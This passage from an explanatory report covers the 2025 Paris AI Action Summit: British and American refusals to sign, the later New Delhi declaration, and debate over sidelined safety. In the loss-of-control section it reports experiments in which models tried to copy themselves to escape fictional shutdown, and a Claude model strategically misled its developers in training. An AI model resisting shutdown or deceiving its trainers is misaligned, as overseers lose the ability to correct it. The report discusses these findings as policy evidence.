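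Members of Parliament and peers asked the government why it had not signed. Lord Vallance, a minister of state, repeated the two reasons in a written answer on 26 February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark gave more detail on 7 March, writing that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part (Parallel Parliament). The UK had therefore tried to change the Statement before rejecting it.

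On 29 April, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance promised to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament), but the government does not appear to have published his reply. In July, the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why the government had refused to sign (Parallel Parliament). The letter he received, Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons in almost the same words and added that any British AI law would have to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security".

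The only hint of a different objection comes from an anonymous person close to the British government, who told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". This is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text was not clear or demanding enough, unless the two remarks referred to different passages.

### Was Britain following Washington?

Many observers suspected that the UK had refused to sign in order to stay close to the United States. Tasioulas and colleagues attribute the decision to "a strategic alignment with the US" and to Britain's existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Meyer, in *The Paris AI Summit*, wondered whether the "special relationship" had mattered more than the text's faults. The law firm Pinsent Masons also suggested considering that the new Labour government wanted to repair relations with the EU while benefiting from a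 change in American trade policy. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain.

The British government repeatedly denied that its decision was linked to the American one. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). When asked on television the next day whether Britain had sided with the new administration, the communities minister, Alex Norris, answered that "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That would be surprising for a close ally negotiating the same text, especially after the press had discussed a possible American refusal for days.

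Britain's decision to join the sustainability coalition is stronger evidence against the alignment theory than these denials. The Americans reportedly disliked the Statement's environmental language, so a government that mainly wanted to please Washington could have stayed out. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls alignment an "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks for causes in British politics, where Labour had planned to regulate AI but was now delaying its bill.

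DGA Group offers another explanation, that the British saw the Statement as a step back from the Bletchley Park declaration, around which they had built the summit series. One British official complained to the firm that 950 of the 1,000 people the French had invited were irrelevant to the challenges of frontier models. This fits the objection about national security, as does the government's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But DGA Group reads the new name as an attempt to avoid the word "safety", which the Trump administration associated with issues such as bias, so the renaming also supports the alignment theory.

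The two explanations can both be true. The British had tried and failed to change the text, which suggests that they had real objections. Acting on those objections became much easier once the United States had decided not to sign, because Britain would not be alone and might have lost some goodwill in Washington by signing.

### Reactions to the refusals

The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility as a world leader" in safe and ethical AI. Its main concern was misinformation. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that ministers were leaving technology companies to decide how to define, label and handle misleading AI-generated content. The Statement's brief promise on false content would have changed little about this. Dudfield's point about reputation is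 stronger, because Britain had started the summit series but did not sign its latest declaration.

UKAI, a British trade body for AI companies, "cautiously" welcomed the UK's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. UKAI also questioned how the industry could balance environmental responsibility with its growing need for energy.

Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the dispute mattered less than the summit's new institutions, such as Current AI. He told Computer Weekly that the meetings "that really matter are the ones that result in institutions, money, change and delivery".

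The American and British decisions not to sign stood out more because China did sign. China had declined to sign at the Seoul summit, and DGA Group took its change of position as a sign that Beijing was serious about the process. Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador, thought that China saw a chance to lead on AI governance. Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security. But the signature is weak evidence of any larger plan, because the text commits China to very little and leaves out the criticism that the Americans reportedly wanted to add.

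Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI commentary that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused to sign. Meyer lists Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye among the countries missing from the signatories, but a government could also be missing because it had not yet decided or had not taken part in the talks.

The French hosts avoided a public quarrel. The Élysée said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Later lists of signatories added only Cambodia. In his closing speech, Macron agreed with Vance that Europe should cut red tape, but defended regulation as a condition of public trust, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

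Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French institute for international relations, more bluntly called the refusals "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", because the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies to back a text on human rights. She found the British refusal more unexpected than the American one, since the Bletchley declaration had gone in roughly the same direction.

### What both countries accepted in New Delhi

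India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. This time both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which quotes the official release, lists them among the endorsing countries, alongside China and Russia. ThePrint (2026) also lists them.

The New Delhi Declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026). *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian government's news service News On AIR, put the total at 88 countries and international organisations. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

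The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the text that EU member states received a few days before that summit. The text differs from the Paris Statement on almost every subject the Americans had reportedly objected to.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title; gender equality and linguistic diversity in the text | Benefits "shared by humanity"; no mention of "inclusive", gender or diversity |
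| Environment | Sustainability as a priority; an observatory of AI's energy impact | Energy-efficient AI systems; no mention of sustainability |
| United Nations | Support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | No mention |
| International governance | Stronger coordination as a priority | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Safety and security | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; "industry-led voluntary measures" |

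The word "voluntary" appears once in the Paris Statement and ten times in the New Delhi text, which applies it to nearly every project it mentions.

This comparison supports the reports about American motives in Paris. The United States endorsed a large international declaration alongside China once the language on inclusion, sustainability and the UN was gone. Its general position had not softened. Around the time of the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said that the United States "categorically rejects" global AI governance, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Global AI Summit Backs New Delhi Declaration as U.S. Rejects Centralized Oversight*. The United States could still endorse the declaration because the text that the EU circulated does not contain the word "governance". The wording is probably only part of the explanation, since a different host and another year of diplomacy may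 also have helped.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its refusal in Paris. The New Delhi text is no clearer than the Paris Statement on global governance, and on security it notes only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. If these two gaps were enough to refuse the first text, they should have been enough to refuse the second. British ministers may have expected less from the New Delhi text, or may have decided that another refusal would isolate the UK. But the most obvious difference is that the United States also signed in 2026.

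## The criticism that the summit sidelined safety

Britain complained that the Statement contained too little about national security. People who work on AI safety were much more critical. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the failure to address catastrophic risks as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

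The critics claimed that the Statement dropped commitments from the earlier summits, that the programme gave safety only a marginal place, and that the organisers dismissed catastrophic risk. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### A change France had announced

The new emphasis was predictable by February 2025. Seven months earlier, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control. The French government's AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, had largely treated those risks as hype and suspected that they were used to justify rules protecting the dominant American companies from competition.

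Pouget thought the French message of openness and innovation would appeal to the many countries whose main worry was missing out on AI. But he warned that denying the risks would antagonise allies. He advised France to offer its own answer to dangers such as concentrated power, disrupted labour markets and the erasure of languages.

Bouverot explained the summit's name in the same month. She told the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) that "safety" tends to focus on risks and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, but said the summit should "take stock" of existing ones. She also wanted to continue work on testing and to develop standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

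### The Bletchley Park and Seoul texts

The 28 countries and the European Union represented at Bletchley Park, including France and India, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to build policies to address them.

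Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with the "ambition" of developing proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

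| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest harms | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons of mass destruction; evasion of human oversight | None named |
| Thresholds for severe risk | None | Proposals planned before Paris | None |
| Testing frontier models | Evaluation metrics and testing tools | External evaluations; shared testing guidelines | No mention |
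| Scientific evidence | A research network on frontier AI safety | Anticipation of the final International AI Safety Report | Support for a UN panel; no mention of the Safety Report |
| Developers of frontier AI | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "Particular responsibility" for safety | Voluntary commitments "noted" |

The claim about dropped commitments is therefore largely correct. The word "risks" appears only once in the Paris text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, in the promise on information integrity. The signatories did not advance their earlier agreements, though they did not withdraw any of them.

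France is not solely responsible. The Seoul ministers had stated an ambition without naming anyone to carry it out, and the United States and the United Kingdom shared that ambition. The ministers had also begun to widen the agenda, with long passages on small firms, energy-efficient chips and linguistic diversity. Unlike Paris, however, they kept detailed language on severe risks.

An analysis by Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, argues that "noted" is very weak diplomatic language, just short of ignoring the companies' voluntary commitments, though it otherwise welcomes the summit's change of direction. The verb isn't conclusive by itself, since the Seoul ministers also "noted" the interim version of the Safety Report. But they also promised work on future reports, while the Paris signatories promised nothing further on the commitments.

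### The International AI Safety Report

The most surprising omission from the Statement is the International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January 2025 to inform the Paris discussions. Ninety-six experts led by Yoshua Bengio assessed the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, according to *International AI Safety Report*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The French nominee, Guillaume Avrin, came from the government's own AI coordination office, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the hosts almost certainly knew about the work.

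Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI commentary that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room", a phrase Transformer also used. Bengio also had ten minutes to present the report at an outside event, according to the programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI evaluation and learning from high stakes industries and technologies*. Participants could therefore hear about the findings in Paris, but the report was far less central than its commissioning had suggested it would be.

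AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report* gives a more sympathetic explanation. It describes the Safety Report as long and "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit whose aim was "tools not rules". This may explain why the organisers gave the report so little room, but people building tools also need to know which risks those tools should reduce. Bengio's group continued the scientific work, publishing an update in October 2025 and a second full edition on 3 February 2026.

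### Safety in the programme

Investment was far more prominent. Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for France the day before the summit opened. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a European Policy Centre commentary, reports that European companies then pledged €150 billion, alongside €58 billion in public funds. On 11 February, thousands of entrepreneurs attended a "business day" at the start-up campus Station F. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that the event looked more like a technology industry conference than like the earlier safety meetings.

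Much of the discussion of frontier AI took place outside the main summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris. AI Safety Connect, one of the larger side events, was held by invitation on 9 February. According to the OECD's listing, it included panels on international cooperation, government safety institutes and safety at frontier AI companies.

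In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet criticise the summit but acknowledge that the side events demonstrated progress in research on managing AI risks. In a blog post, Partnership on AI credits the wider agenda with drawing thousands of people and hundreds of organisations into side events, including some on frontier safety. The post's author sat on the steering committee and the organisation endorsed the Statement, so this is not an outside assessment.

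Speakers inside the Grand Palais also addressed safety, though often in a different sense. They discussed shared software against hate speech and child sexual abuse, according to Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk is therefore too strong for the programme as a whole, though it fits the discussion of extreme risks much better.

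### What the trust track delivered

The summit's own safety work came mainly from the Trust in AI track under Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The AI Action Summit press kit promised work on cybersecurity, manipulated information and the serious risks of malicious use, as well as a review of the companies' voluntary commitments.

The cybersecurity work produced the clearest results. ANSSI led a risk analysis that 19 international partners signed, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, as listed in ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025). The agency summarised the findings in ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It concluded that ordinary attacks, such as hijacking a user's account, remained the most credible threat to AI systems. It also described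 three kinds of attack specific to AI:

- Poisoning alters the training data or the model. For example, an attacker could make a surveillance system ignore anyone wearing a certain colour.
- Extraction recovers confidential information, such as a vaccine formula, from a model or its training data.
- Evasion changes the input to mislead the system, as when a criminal adjusts a bank transfer so that a fraud detector misses it.

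ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise on 11 February, which it describes in *AI & Cyber* (2025). About 200 professionals of 20 nationalities worked through two scenarios in which attackers compromised an AI system through its suppliers. About 50 facilitators and observers also took part. Participants recommended testing models against malicious prompts, isolating training environments and protecting model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. They also warned that giving AI systems autonomy over critical functions could make an organisation less resilient. ANSSI published the exercise materials in English so that others could repeat it.

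These were practical results, and more countries backed the risk analysis than founded the public interest AI platform. But they dealt mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits had focused on what the most capable models might do if people misused them or lost control of them. Better protection of model weights would help with both problems, since a stolen model can be run without its developer's safeguards, but a model that is secure against attackers can still be dangerous.

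The review of company commitments tested continuity with Seoul more directly. Sixteen companies, including France's Mistral AI, had promised to publish by the Paris summit their frameworks for managing severe risks, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The frameworks were to explain which risks the companies would consider intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model.

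The organisers appear never to have published the promised review, and Campos and Touzet write that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies. At least ten of the sixteen companies did produce frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A public review in Paris could have shown who had met the deadline and whether the frameworks contained usable thresholds. Bouverot had proposed this kind of stocktaking as the alternative to new promises, so its absence is one of the strongest points in the critics' favour.

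### "Science fiction" and "no evidence"

When Transformer published the leaked draft, it reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. She had used both phrases in a press interview shortly before the summit, but about different things.

Bouverot's "no evidence" remark was about AI systems escaping human control, a possibility the Paris agenda did not mention. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said. Like Verdier's earlier doubts about existential risk, this was a judgement about the present and did not rule out the risk in future. She did not make the same claim about other catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. Describing the mood in late 2023, when the Bletchley Park summit took place amid the excitement over ChatGPT, she said, "There was a bit of a science fiction moment."

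Transformer's version therefore merged two remarks and broadened them. Still, the organisers used the phrase "science fiction" so often that the critics' impression is understandable. Bouverot told the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Campos and Touzet report that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

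Bouverot sometimes used the phrase more innocuously. According to the Assemblée nationale, she told French deputies that trying out AI helps people see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, not as science fiction. She also acknowledged public concern about "a loss of control" in an article published just after the summit, but did not say whether she shared it (Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*).

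### The evidence on loss of control

Bouverot's statement about evidence was already open to challenge when she made it. In December 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research had reported experiments in which leading models, faced with a fictional threat of being shut down, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server. The attempts took place in artificial tests and failed. They were evidence that models could behave in a worrying way, but not that they could escape control in practice.

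In the same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported a test in which a version of Anthropic's Claude model strategically misled its developers during training. Experts disagreed widely about how likely humans were to lose control of AI. Bengio argued before the summit that recent papers showed AI systems developing self-preservation goals, and that nobody could still dismiss the danger as science fiction.

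Bengio and Bouverot also disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. Bengio invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act to prevent a severe danger even before scientists agree about it. Bouverot wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Her position would have been easier to defend if the summit had given more room to the Safety Report, the main attempt to set out that consensus.

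AI capabilities were meanwhile improving quickly. On a test of real software engineering problems, the best model scored 2% at the start of 2024, 49% by October and 71.7% by December. This pace supports Amodei's complaint that Paris lacked urgency, although such tests are imperfect measures of intelligence and skill at programming does not show that a model would resist human control.

Later research made Bouverot's statement harder to defend. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the October 2025 update to the Safety Report presented new evidence of difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI models. Because of these difficulties, developers may find it harder to notice and correct a model that behaves badly. They do not amount to an escape from human control or show that a catastrophe is likely.

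### Arguments over the wider agenda

Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the Statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He thought it indefensible to ignore superintelligent AI while the companies building it admitted it could end all life. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* likewise called it troubling that safety had become "an afterthought" just as industry leaders were predicting radical change.

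Bouverot answered that international discussion of AI had to matter to more people. She wrote in the press kit that respondents around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. On the podcast, she had asked what a summit about frontier models would mean for ordinary citizens, compared with one about detecting cancer or improving education. Her argument is a good reason to add subjects and participants, but a weaker reason to leave out severe risks, which would also affect the countries that earlier meetings had excluded.

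Other supporters of the change questioned the old priorities more directly. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion and the future of work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) called the move "all to the good" for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. But it argued that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human intelligence. How long a government can safely wait therefore depends on how fast AI progresses, and Amodei and the supporters of the new agenda disagreed most about that.

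Diplo disputes the idea that Paris ignored risk, arguing that the Statement gave more weight to near-term risks, such as those to jobs and consumers, and to the medium-term danger of market concentration. These are close to the risks that Pouget had advised France to emphasise. A broader view of risk can justify this change in focus, but it doesn't explain why the Statement contains few firm measures against these risks either. Transformer pointed out that on energy and jobs, the signatories went little further than supporting observatories, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" at the summit.

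People who found the summit disappointing disagreed about why. Tasioulas and colleagues also called it a missed opportunity, but they blamed the failure of democratic governments to agree on regulation, not the reduced attention to existential risk. Partnership on AI was more positive and found the broad support for the text, including China's, encouraging. Tegmark's organisation had wanted countries not to sign. The choice for countries was partly between accepting a weak text with broad support and publicly refusing to sign, which might have put pressure on the drafters.

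The critics also differed on what should happen next. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against bringing the Bletchley Park agenda back into the main summits, because combining it with innovation, inclusion and present-day harms would produce weak results on all of them. He proposed a separate process in which governments and technical experts would focus on the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet preferred to split future summits into two tracks, with a new forum as the fallback. Torchio, who regretted the lack of safety commitments but called Macron's wider ambitions "commendable", thought the existing summits were still the best hope for international coordination. A smaller forum could make faster progress on frontier AI, but it would probably leave out many of the countries the Paris organisers had tried to include.
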